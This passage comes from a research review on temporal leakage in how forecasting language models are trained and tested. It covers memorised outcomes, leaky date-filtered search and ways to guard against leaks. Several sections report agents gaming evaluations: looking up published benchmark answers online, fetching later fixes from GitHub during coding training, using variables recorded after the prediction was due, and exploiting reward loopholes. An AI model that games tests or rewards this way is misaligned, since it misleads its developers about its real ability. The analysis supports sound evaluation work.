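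They tested three models on 2,769 questions, of which 1,942 resolved before every model's cutoff and 827 resolved after. The later questions served as a control because the models should not have been able to remember the answers. The table compares TimeSPEC with a simple instruction to respect the date.

| Model | Leakage on control questions, instruction only | Leakage on older questions, instruction only | Leakage on older questions, TimeSPEC | Brier score on older questions, instruction only | Brier score on older questions, TimeSPEC |
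|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.6% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 0.195 | 0.161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.132 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.161 | 0.161 |

The Brier scores held steady or improved because TimeSPEC could search and the instructed models could not.

Leaks matter most when there is little legitimate evidence to forecast from. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B ranked stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020. It scored 0.704 with the date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, where random rankings average 0.5, so much of its apparent skill was probably memory of the pandemic. TimeSPEC made almost no difference on US Supreme Court cases, where precedents and legal arguments are available in advance.

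These leakage rates are probably underestimates, because the method checks only what the model writes, and Li and colleagues showed that reasoning with no visible leak can still rely on recall. TimeSPEC has the same weakness because the model that makes the final forecast still has its old weights and can recognise the question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter blocks remembered information without removing it from the model.

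### When one training question answers another

Forecasting training can itself teach a model the outcomes of events. Suppose a model trains on a question about who will win a presidential election, and the reward reinforces the rollouts that favoured the winner. If the next question is about who will win the primaries of the winner's party, which took place months earlier, a model that has learned who became president can work out the answer.

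Paleka and colleagues consider sorting the questions by date, so that the model learns about earlier events first. But sorting by either the date a question is asked or the date it resolves can leak later outcomes. Suppose question A, asked in January, resolves in June, and question B, asked in February, resolves in March. If the trainer sorts by the date of asking, the model learns June's outcome from A before it answers B as if it were February. If the trainer sorts by resolution date, the model learns March's outcome from B before it answers A as if it were January. To prevent both leaks, each question's forecast cutoff must come after the resolution of every question the model has already trained on. With questions that take six months to resolve, this allows only two rounds of updates per year of data.

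Paleka and colleagues' main objection to sorting is that, even when done perfectly, it teaches the model to forecast only a short time ahead. If the model has already learned outcomes up to October, a question asked in November about December requires it to predict only a month or two beyond those outcomes. This is a serious limitation for forecasts years ahead, but it matters less for a forecaster that reads current news, since it is allowed to use information from October anyway.

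Live training, such as Han and colleagues' daily loop, removes the leak between questions, because later updates can't affect a forecast already stored. If questions took longer to resolve, however, the trainer would update the current model with forecasts from a much older version.

### Repeated passes and shuffled data

Two projects seem to disagree about how much the order and repetition of questions matter. Turtel and colleagues used each question once, in date order. Their paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, reports that repeated passes cause severe overfitting because the model "learns the future". Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training data, and their final run went through the data five times.

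These findings are compatible because one is about repetition and the other is about order. In a single pass, the answer to a yes-or-no question gives the model at most one bit of information about the event, and one small update may barely store it. Each further pass strengthens the memory. Repetition also makes order less important, because from the second pass on, the model has already trained on every outcome. If Chandak and colleagues compared the two orders over several passes, they would have had little chance of seeing a difference.

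Chandak and colleagues also used different questions, taking at most one from each article and mostly asking for names. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a name only if the model sometimes guesses it, whereas on a yes-or-no question the model can move its probability towards the remembered answer. Finally, they compared the two orders on questions from July 2025, after all their training events. Remembered outcomes would rarely help on those questions, so the comparison could miss memorisation that did not harm forecasting in general.

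To settle the matter, someone could train the same model on sorted and shuffled data, for one pass and for five. Some test questions would need to have answers that follow from other training questions.

### What the remedies achieve

The safest rule for an open model is to use only questions whose forecast cutoff falls after the model's release, because developers cannot have trained the released weights on later events. The rule is less reliable for models available only through a company's servers, since the company can change the model or its system prompt after release.

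Training projects often break this rule. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues state that Qwen3-32B cannot remember their training outcomes because the events resolved after its knowledge cutoff. But Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and their training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, before the model's release in April 2025. The untrained model's near-chance score on later questions does not show what it knew about the training events. Chandak and colleagues also trained on events from before April 2025, and they accept that some may predate the model's knowledge cutoff. They used the release date only to protect their test set.

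The problem persists in Thinking Machines' public recipe, whose training events all closed before October 20, 2025. One of the two models it recommends, GLM-5.3, has a stated cutoff three months later, so its training data may contain every answer. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, has a stated cutoff of September 2025, so at most a few weeks of events closed too late to be in its training data. The recipe does put all markets on the same event in the same set, training or validation, so a market in one set can't reveal the answer to a market on that event in the other.

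Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. This is easier than waiting for events after the release, but it would not have covered GPT-3.5 Turbo's seven months. Training on each question only once is a sensible precaution against memorising outcomes, but it requires more questions and does not address outcomes the model learned in pretraining.

Sarkar and Vafa's preferred solution is a model trained only on text written before a chosen date and not selected with hindsight. Several such models exist, including one whose text ends in 1914, and Zhang and colleagues list Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT as more recent attempts. A model whose text ended in 2010 could practise long-range forecasts on more than a decade of resolved events without waiting for the results. However, each cutoff requires a new model, and as of 2024 these models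 were much smaller than the leading ones. Any tuning data would also have to predate the cutoff. Forecasting training would teach the model about later outcomes, so the trainer would have to go back to the original weights before the model could practise from 2010 again.

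## Leaks through search and retrieved documents

A model that has not memorized an event's outcome can still find it in retrieved documents. Most forecasting systems let the model search the web or give it articles to read, because recent news makes forecasts more accurate. In a backtest, these documents should contain only information that was public before the forecast cutoff. Retrieval contamination occurs when later information reaches the model through them.

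The common precaution is to search today's web and keep the pages with old dates. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, use a little notation to show why this is not the same as having searched on the earlier date. Let W_t be everything on the web at time t, and let S(Q, W) be the results of running the queries Q on W. A trainer who searches at a later time T and keeps the pages dated t or earlier obtains

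{d ∈ S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t}.

Someone who ran the same queries at time t obtained

S(Q, W_t).

Everything in the live results, S(Q, W_t), was public at time t, whatever dates the pages carry. The filtered results may include later information, because W_T holds the pages as they read today and date(d) is only a label. If a publisher replaces the preview of a match with the final score, the page may keep its old date and pass the filter with the answer in it. The filter also removes pages it should keep, since it rejects any page without a date, even one that was online at time t. Both problems are common. Of the roughly 102,000 documents that Tao and colleagues collected in September 2026, only 36.8% had a date. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date later than the day of collection, usually because a preview carried the date of the coming event.

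### How later information gets into old pages

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) traced leaks in date-limited searches to several causes. The simplest is that publishers update their pages. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's date-filtered search returned a database of missile launches that went online in 2017 but had been updated with launches through 2023.

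An article can also stay the same while the page around it changes. For the missile question, the search found a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements can leak later information in the same way.

The date printed on a page may be wrong, so checking it doesn't rule out a leak. One page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which revealed the answer to a 2021 question about whether the alliance would gain a member before 2024. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 14, 2024 that highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, which the Nobel committee announced in October 2024.

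A search engine's ranking can reveal later events even if every page is old and unchanged. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people associated the date with politics until a crowd stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Results for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Today's search engines are trained on recent data, so they may rank pages that later became important higher than they did at the time, though the researchers cannot prove that later events caused the rankings in these two searches.

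Suppose that newspapers report ten takeover rumours in one week and only one of the takeovers happens. If the article about that one now ranks first, a model can guess which rumour was true, even though all ten articles are genuine and correctly dated. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, makes a similar point and adds that the snippets under search results can leak too. Search engines generate these short extracts when the search is run, so they may reflect later events even when the page does not.

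Missing information can also leak an answer. For a question from October 2021 about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there had been none. Similarly, if a model learns that its date filter usually lets news of an event through, it could treat finding no such news in a search as evidence that the event didn't happen.

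### How often date filters fail

To measure these leaks, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, limiting the results to pages dated before the question opened. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then compared each page with the known outcome and graded the leak from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (the answer itself).

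About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page contained a major leak (a grade of 3 or 4) for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. The grades are imperfect but usable. On 134 pages that people also graded, the model's grade matched theirs 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Leaks were more common for older cutoffs, presumably because the pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for cutoffs in 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025.

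The researchers then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of the Google pages and asked it to forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only the pages that contained major leaks, fewer than five per question on average, it scored 0.108. This difference overstates the effect of leaks on a typical question, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and gave the model the leaking pages without the 70 or so clean ones that would normally accompany them.

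Tao and colleagues ran an experiment closer to what a trainer would do. They recorded search results for 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market, while the questions were still open. They later repeated two of the queries for each of 60 settled questions, with and without each search service's date filter. A judge model, given the outcomes, marked the results that contained later information and the questions for which those results all but stated the outcome. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the date-filtered results and, for comparison, from the results recorded while the questions were open.

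| Search results | Brier score with date filter | Questions with outcome revealed, no date filter | Questions with outcome revealed, date filter | Results that leak, no date filter | Results that leak, date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serper | 0.194 | 73% | 43% | 32% | 17% |
| Tavily | 0.137 | 87% | 60% | 42% | 18% |
| Exa | 0.080 | 90% | 92% | 31% | 27% |
| Parallel | not available | 90% | not available | 37% | not available |
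| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 0.224 (no filter) | 10% | not needed | 3% | not needed |

The recorded results should contain no leaks, so the last row is a check on the judge. Most of the results the judge flagged in that row were false alarms or contained facts that were already public, such as a review score that had already passed the threshold in the question.

The filters failed in different ways. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the cutoff, but it let through the 61% of results that had no date. Serper, which supplies Google's results, still returned some pages dated after the cutoff. Tavily gives no dates, so its users can't check whether its filter worked. Parallel's filter can only exclude pages from before a date, so it is no use for a backtest. These questions had settled only recently, so a recent cutoff offers little protection. Of the 60 questions,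 44 were about sports or culture, where a single page with a final score reveals the answer, so leaks may be less common on slower political questions.

These effects are large compared with the gains from training. Training improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket forecaster by 0.025. Compared with the recorded results, date-filtered results improved Gemini's score by 0.087 with Tavily, 0.144 with Exa, and a statistically insignificant 0.030 with Serper. In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, the leaking pages improved the score by 0.134. At that rate, leaks on fewer than one question in five would produce an apparent gain of 0.025. These ratios are only rough because the models and questions differ, and they are not evidence that Turtel and colleagues' own headlines leaked. But they mean that a trainer who relies on a date filter cannot tell an improvement of this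 size from a leak.

### Filters that read each page

A stronger safeguard is to have a program or a second model check each result before the forecaster receives it. *Do Your Own Research* uses three layers of filtering. First, a blocklist excludes prediction-market sites and known copies of them. A program then looks for publication dates, drops results from after the cutoff and deletes lines that contain later facts. Finally, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, receives each result with the question and the cutoff and decides whether to keep it, which is meant to catch undated pages and indirect hints. Haiku made no mistakes on a set of labelled examples, but this test doesn't measure how much later information gets through during training. The four other models tested tended to discard valid evidence.

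Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, measured how often leaks get through a similar filter. Their filter model receives a search result and the cutoff, but not the question or the answer. It drops any result that mentions or may mention an event after the cutoff, even if the event was only scheduled or predicted. A different model checked 10,000 results that had passed the filter and found facts from after the cutoff in 137 (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed all 137 leaks and found none in a sample of 1,000 results that the checking model had cleared.

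If 1.37% of results leak, the share of forecasts affected is higher, because each forecast can draw on several results. In this benchmark, a model can run four searches that return up to five results each, and the filter keeps about two fifths of them, leaving seven or eight. If leaks were spread at random, about one forecast in ten would draw on at least one leaking result. The true share is probably lower, because leaks on the same event tend to occur together.

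The filter also removes a lot of legitimate evidence, since it keeps only 40–43% of the results. Ma and colleagues measured the effect by having four models answer 300 multiple-choice questions. The models scored 41–45 points out of 100 without search, 72–73 with search and only the date filter, and 56–61 with search and both filters. Removing the flagged results lowered each model's score by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points separating the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. Some of the lost points came from leaks, and others from schedules and predictions that a forecaster could properly have used.

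The filter was sometimes wrong. For a question about the 2026 Hugo Awards for science fiction and fantasy, it removed a page from September 2025 as too recent, although the cutoff was in April 2026. The forecasting model searched four times for the list of nominees and received only four of a possible twenty results.

Even a filter that works perfectly can let the answer through if its cutoff date is too late. One question was who would finish in the top three at the Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was June 8, 2026, so Ma and colleagues allowed documents dated up to June 7, but a report from that day already named the top three. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts, while another didn't search and was wrong every time.

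A less strict filter preserves more evidence. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) use a model to check only whether a page's text was public before the cutoff, so plans and predictions from before that date pass. The model first removes leftover sidebars and lists of recommendations, so that a new headline beside an old article doesn't disqualify it. If the remaining text contains later information or its timing is unclear, the model withholds the whole page, as it did for 16% of about 303,000 pages. When the researchers had 3,087 pages reviewed again with more reasoning, the second review found later information in 14 pages (0.5%) that had passed the first. No person checked these judgements, so the true rate could be higher if both reviews missed the same leaks.

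Wang and colleagues also explain why the filter should not be given the outcome. Another system, Agentic Time Machine, gives its filter both the question and the outcome. In one case, that filter withheld a forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome, even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement. If this happened often, the filter would remove correct predictions and leave the wrong ones. A model trained on the remaining documents could then learn to discount good sources.

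Filtering can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that pointed towards the wrong outcome until its publisher updated it. A forecaster at the time might have read the original version and been misled. In the backtest, the filter removes the updated page, so the forecaster never sees the misleading version.

### When a refusal is a hint

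A filter's refusal might itself help a model guess the answer, though this is an inference from how the filters work, not a measured effect. In one example from *Do Your Own Research*, the cutoff was June 11, 2026, and the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to open a Wikipedia page about the negotiations. The software replied that it had rejected the page for containing dates after the cutoff, and it gave one of them, June 18. The model could have inferred that something worth recording happened that day. The hint could have misled it, because no qualifying meeting took place.

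Over many questions, though, refusals could carry real information. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the main page about it gets rejected 80% of the time if the event happened and 40% of the time if it didn't. After a rejection, the chance that the event happened is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.

If the page passes the filter, the chance falls to 8%. This works even if the filter isn't given the question, because the later text on a page depends on what happened.

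Removing results without a message is safer but may not be enough. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues replace the results they filter out, so a short list can give the model the same hint as a refusal. A trainer could fill the gaps with the next acceptable results and give the same error message for a rejected page as for a broken link. The trainer could also check whether the number of rejected pages in past rollouts predicts the outcome.

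Training can change how a model responds to refusals. In *Do Your Own Research*, training reduced attempted searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, partly because the model repeated fewer searches after empty or filtered results. The paper attributes this to better discipline in handling evidence, which is plausible. The change doesn't show that the model had learned to infer outcomes from refusals.

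### Archives, stored pages and recorded searches

A trainer can use documents saved earlier instead of trying to remove leaks from a search of today's web. The easiest option is a news archive with reliable dates. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models find useful information, uses the news service AskNews for this reason and avoids Google because its date limits are unreliable. This works as long as the publication dates are right and the articles have not changed since publication.

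The archive built by Wang and colleagues dates each page by when Common Crawl, a project that continually copies web pages, captured it, rather than by its publication date. A page captured before the cutoff must have been public by then. For a cutoff of July 1, 2026, the archive holds about 20.1 million captures of news pages, plus the last version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. To prevent ranking leaks, its search uses BM25, a formula that favours documents containing the query's words and gives more weight to rare words. The search calculates how rare each word is only from documents in the archive, so later events can't affect the ranking. Paleka and colleagues recommend such simple ranking methods but warn that the documents these methods find may be much less useful than those found by a modern search engine.

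The main drawback of a news archive is that it omits other kinds of pages. Wang and colleagues compared it with a combination of the archive and their screened web search. They used the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. Across eight models, the archive alone provided about four fifths of the improvement that the combination did. It did worse on technology, health and culture, where it added 1.7 to 3.5 points on average and the combination added 4.0 to 6.3, probably because these questions depend on pages from companies, regulators and trade publications. Screened web search alone scored slightly higher than the archive for all eight models. That advantage could come from better evidence or from leaks, but it is small enough that large leaks are unlikely.

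Trainers can add a safety margin by ending the archive some time before the event. A gap of one week, for example, would have excluded the Monaco report and would also protect against dates that are wrong by a few days. However, the model then can't see the latest news, which is often the most useful. A gap also doesn't help with an article whose date is wrong by years, so it can't replace capture dates. Chandak and colleagues' model, OpenForecaster, also uses an offline news archive.

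Trainers can create a different problem if they choose questions to fit an archive. Wang and colleagues report that Hindcast, a backtest built on old Reddit posts, keeps only Polymarket questions for which the posts strongly supported the side that later won. A model trained on such questions would rarely see public opinion turn out wrong, and could learn to trust it too much.

FutureSearch collects a much wider range of documents. While each question is still open, FutureSearch's research agents save 10,000 to 20,000 pages for it, mostly news but also datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. The forecasting model later searches these pages without internet access. FutureSearch's first set had about 150 questions, and its second has 1,500, with about 15 million pages.

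Storing pages preserves their content, but later events can still affect their order in search results. According to Wang and colleagues, FutureSearch's search tool runs a live Google search and then drops every page that is not in the store. Pages that later events made prominent can therefore still rank near the top, as the tool's developers acknowledge. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that the dated web snapshot it provides for engineering tasks does not control for search rankings. A ranking method like that of Wang and colleagues would prevent this leak. The store also has to be planned before the events happen, and a model with a later knowledge cutoff needs new questions and a new store.

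The strongest protection is to save search results while the question is open. Tao and colleagues query four search services every two days and save what each one returns. These snapshots preserve both the text and the service's choice of pages, so later edits and rankings cannot affect them. They can contain the answer only if it was already public, in which case the question needed no forecast by then.

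The drawback is that the forecasting model can't run its own searches. Another model wrote the queries in advance, so anything it did not search for is missing. When Tao and colleagues looked at cases where models did much worse than the market, their judge model attributed almost three times as much of the difference to public information missing from the results as to misreading them. The choice of search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference among the four main models on the same evidence. Recording results from several services would reduce this problem, since about four in five of the addresses appeared in only one service's results.

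The searches for all 150 questions cost about $130, so 10,000 questions would cost about $9,000 at the same rate. But recording is slow. Last year's search results can't be recorded now, so a trainer has to record results while questions are open and wait for them to resolve before training. Recorded results are suited to improving how a model turns evidence into a probability. For teaching a model to search, an archive that dates its captures and ranks results itself is a better compromise, because the model can still choose its queries.

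### Copying forecasts that were already public

A market price from before the forecast cutoff was available at the time, so using it is not temporal leakage. But a model that copies the price has only found someone else's forecast. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. If a model can read those forecasts, matching the crowd is weak evidence of its own forecasting ability.

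*Do Your Own Research* measured how much the price helps. With access to it, every model tested had a Brier score between 0.186 and 0.215, counting a refusal to answer as a forecast of 50%. The market scored 0.189, and no model reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the small model's by about 0.04, whether or not the small model had been trained to forecast. These differences are several times larger than any training effect the paper measured, so comparing a model that can see prices with one that can't is meaningless.

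Models don't always copy the market price exactly. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the price in a trading simulation, the gap between its forecasts and the price shrank by about half. Gemini's Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's.

An outcome reward encourages a model to copy the market price, because that is easier than improving on it. This habit then fails on questions that have no market. Trainers can block prediction-market sites, but other pages may quote the same odds. Tao and colleagues therefore hide any search result that shows the question's own market price. This removes 6.5% of all results, along with any other information they contained. Deciding whether to hide published expert forecasts is harder, because a good forecaster would read them and weigh them against other evidence.

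Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it. This is a sensible way to test a forecaster, but rewarding a model for that improvement instead of its raw score would not change the usual GRPO training. The market's score is the same for every rollout on a question, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The model would still gain by improving on the price, but it could earn most of the reward by copying it. Training a model to forecast without a market's help requires hiding the price or using questions that nobody has bet on.

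## What training does with a leak

A leak in a test inflates a model's score but leaves the model unchanged, and the tester can often work out how large the error could be. For example, the models in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) predicted the current prices of 512 Polymarket markets from short news summaries, two per market. Eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the price or a figure close to it, and four of these affected the main comparison. The scoring capped the loss on any question at 5 points, so those four could change the gap between two models' average scores by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04.

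Each training update changes the weights that the model uses for every question, so what the model learns from leaking questions can affect its forecasts on all the others.

The argument that leaks in training do lasting harm has three premises: a model gets more reward by using a leak than by reasoning from evidence, training strengthens whatever behavior gets more reward, and leaks disappear when the model forecasts real future events. If all three hold, training on leaky backtests produces a model that is good at finding leaked answers but no better, or even worse, at forecasting.

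### What a leak is worth to the model

Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score and honest forecasts earn 0.75 on average, which is also what a model earns by always answering 50%. A model that finds the answer earns 1. If it can find the answer to 40% of the questions and forecasts the rest as well as before, it earns

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85.

Looking for answers therefore gains the model 0.10 per question, several times what Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket forecaster gained from training. Live questions have no answers to find, so the average falls back to 0.75. In this version, the model has lost no forecasting ability, and the only problem is that its developers overestimate it.

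But looking for answers uses up searches that could have gone to background evidence. Suppose the model earns only 0.70 when it looks for an answer and finds none. It still averages 0.82 in training, ahead of the honest forecaster, but it earns 0.70 on live questions. In general, if the model can find answers to a share f of the questions and honest forecasts earn r, looking for answers pays as long as the loss on each remaining question is smaller than

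f(1 − r)/(1 − f).

Here that is 0.17, so in the worst case training could favour a model that earns only 0.58 on live questions, far less than it would get by always answering 50%. But training also rewards better forecasts on the questions where the model finds no leak, so it should at least push the model towards 50% on those.

GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, so a leak also directly penalises rollouts that forecast without it. If one of four rollouts finds the answer and scores 1 while the other three score 0.75, the group average is 0.8125. The rollout with the answer gets an advantage of +0.1875, and the others get −0.0625 each. The update makes the reasoning in those three less likely even if it was sound. If all four rollouts find the answer, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that a model that remembers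 an outcome can answer without searching or reasoning, so training on such questions improves neither skill.

If the model's search results often contained the outcome during training, it may also learn to treat any confident statement about an event as proof of the outcome. On a live question, such a statement can only be a prediction or a rumour. If the evidence supports a probability of 70% and the model reports 99%, its expected reward falls from 0.79 to 0.71.

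### Whether the premises hold

The experiments on date-filtered search showed large gains from leaking pages, and models sometimes look for answers themselves. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search agents found published answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about obscure facts. A rollout counted as a leak only if a program flagged a search or page request aimed at benchmark-related sites and a judge model then found that the returned text closely matched the question. The paper also measured accuracy with these routes blocked.

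| Model | Rollouts with a leak | Accuracy on those, unblocked | Accuracy on those, blocked | Fall in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |

Leaks helped some models much more than others, because some could answer most of these questions anyway. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions from memory, without any search, and Pang and colleagues suggest that a strong model may guess an answer and search only to confirm it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a similar case in which the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Neither source compares a model before and after training, so this evidence doesn't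 show that training taught the models to look up answers.

Maximising a score can lead to the use of leaked information even without a language model. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build statistical models to predict which hospital patients would die. The data included facts recorded after the prediction was due, such as the length of the stay. A simple program that kept adding whichever variable most improved the score chose all three leaking variables in each of ten runs. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra also used leaking variables in ten runs out of ten when told only to maximise the score.

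When told to predict at the time of admission, both models avoided the leaking variables in all ten runs. A Claude model avoided them with or without the instruction. In older and less well documented runs, DeepSeek's previous model broke the rule in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four. Current models may therefore respect a clear cutoff at the start of training. But these agents were choosing variables, and their own weights did not change. During training, an outcome reward would keep favouring any rollout that broke the rule undetected.

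Most of the evidence that training strengthens such behaviour comes from coding. Models are often trained on bugs in real software that its developers have already fixed. If the copy of the project includes its later history, the model can look up the fix, much as a forecaster can look up an outcome. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models did this during early training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on 147 kinds of task and inspected the rollouts every one to three days. After the researchers deleted the later history from one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

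With a difference that large, the updates must favour fetching the fix. But neither project reports how often the model fetched it before training, so the behaviour may not have been learned. The speed at which training strengthens exploitation also varies. *SimHack* (2026) tracks the share of rollouts that exploit the reward at each training step, and finds that the initial share does not determine when exploitation starts to rise sharply. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI gave models about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole. Qwen models learned to use the loopholes very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for some. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, OpenAI's gpt-oss models extended the behaviour to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Forecasting projects often start from models in these two families,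 so one project's experience with leaks may not apply to another's.

Training can also discourage leaks if the reward penalises them. *TEMPO* (2026) requires a model to date each piece of evidence and penalises any from after the cutoff. The reward for performance counts only when every rollout in the group is free of leaks. If 10% of rollouts leak, a group of eight is clean only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time, so the model has to reduce leaks before it can regularly earn the performance reward. Because the penalty depends on the evidence the model cites, it could train the model to use later information without citing it. Li and colleagues' work on remembered outcomes shows that a model can do this without any visible sign.

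Leaked outcomes disappear in real use, except that some live questions concern events that have already happened. A good forecaster should check for this, so looking for the answer first is a useful habit for a model, provided that it still researches the question properly when it finds nothing.

### The OpenForecaster experiment

The most direct evidence from forecasting comes from Chandak and colleagues, who trained models on questions with and without leaks. DeepSeek v3 wrote the questions from 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. Llama 4 Maverick then checked that the article supported the answer and that the question was about the future and had one definite answer.

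| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Questions written | 744,963 |
| Valid according to the checking model | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed from the text | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answer types, such as numbers, removed | 62,279 |
| Resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the 157,260 selected questions, or over 60,000, contained the exact answer. Llama rewrote most of these to remove the answer, and the rest were discarded after a text search found leftover answers, so the total fell by only 6,760 at this stage.

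The researchers then trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, three times with identical settings. The first run used 30,000 of the original, unfiltered questions, and the model became worse at forecasting. The second used 30,000 questions from which leaked answers had been removed, and the model improved. The third used 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, and the model achieved better accuracy and a better Brier score than in the second run, with a third of the questions and training steps.

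Chandak and colleagues suggest that the first model got worse "perhaps due to shortcut learning", which means learning a trick that works only on the training questions. This is plausible because copying a name from the text earns a high reward if the answer often appears in the question. In a question without a leak, the names in the text are often wrong answers. For example, a question about Ukraine's next prime minister might mention the outgoing one.

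The explanation is tentative because the two training sets may have differed in more than leaks. Most of the original candidates failed the validity check, usually because the article did not clearly support the answer, so the first model also trained on many bad questions. The paper says that only the leaks were removed from the second set, but also that this set was taken after the editing stage, which follows the validity check. If the second set had passed that check, bad answers could account for some of the difference between the models. The project also compared designs on a validation set of only 207 questions, though a change from getting worse to improving is harder to dismiss than a small difference in score.

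A cleaner experiment would train on valid questions with the leaks left in, then count how often the model copies a name from questions without leaks. The result is good evidence that leaky questions can spoil training, but it doesn't show that a model learns to search for leaks, because these leaks were already in the prompt.

### An agent that learned to search less

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi and colleagues let their agent run its own searches during training, so it could have learned to look for leaks. Its attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, which the researchers attribute to better handling of evidence.

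We can't tell from the number of searches alone whether the agent was looking for leaks. A model that learned where to find answers might search less because it could stop as soon as it found one, but there are more ordinary explanations for the decline. The environment allows only three searches per rollout, so an average of 3.8 attempts means the untrained model often kept trying after using up its allowance. Dropping those useless attempts could account for half or more of the decline. The untrained model also failed to submit a forecast in 21% of rollouts. Failing to submit earned a reward of 0.55, while answering 50% earned 0.75, so training rewarded the model for finishing its research in time.

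Forecasting training can reduce searching even when the model never searches during training. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster method, which supplies the articles in the prompt. When they later gave the model search tools, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the same model without this training. Because it did no searches in training, it cannot have learned to search less by finding leaks in search results.

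One published rollout shows the trained agent working on the question about a diplomatic meeting between Donald Trump and Iran. Before its first search, the model wrote that it needed "to be careful not to use outcome words" to avoid information from after the cutoff. It then searched for general background on Trump's Iran policy and the nuclear negotiations.

The sentence shows that the model distinguished between looking for evidence and looking for the outcome. It may have been following the rules, perhaps by repeating an instruction in its system prompt, or it may have learned that searches for outcomes return nothing and waste its allowance. One rollout isn't enough to tell which. This rollout also comes from a version of the test in which the model could look up the market price, though it did not. On the same question, Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training in this environment, came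 closer to searching for the outcome with the query "Trump Iran direct meeting summit June 2026".

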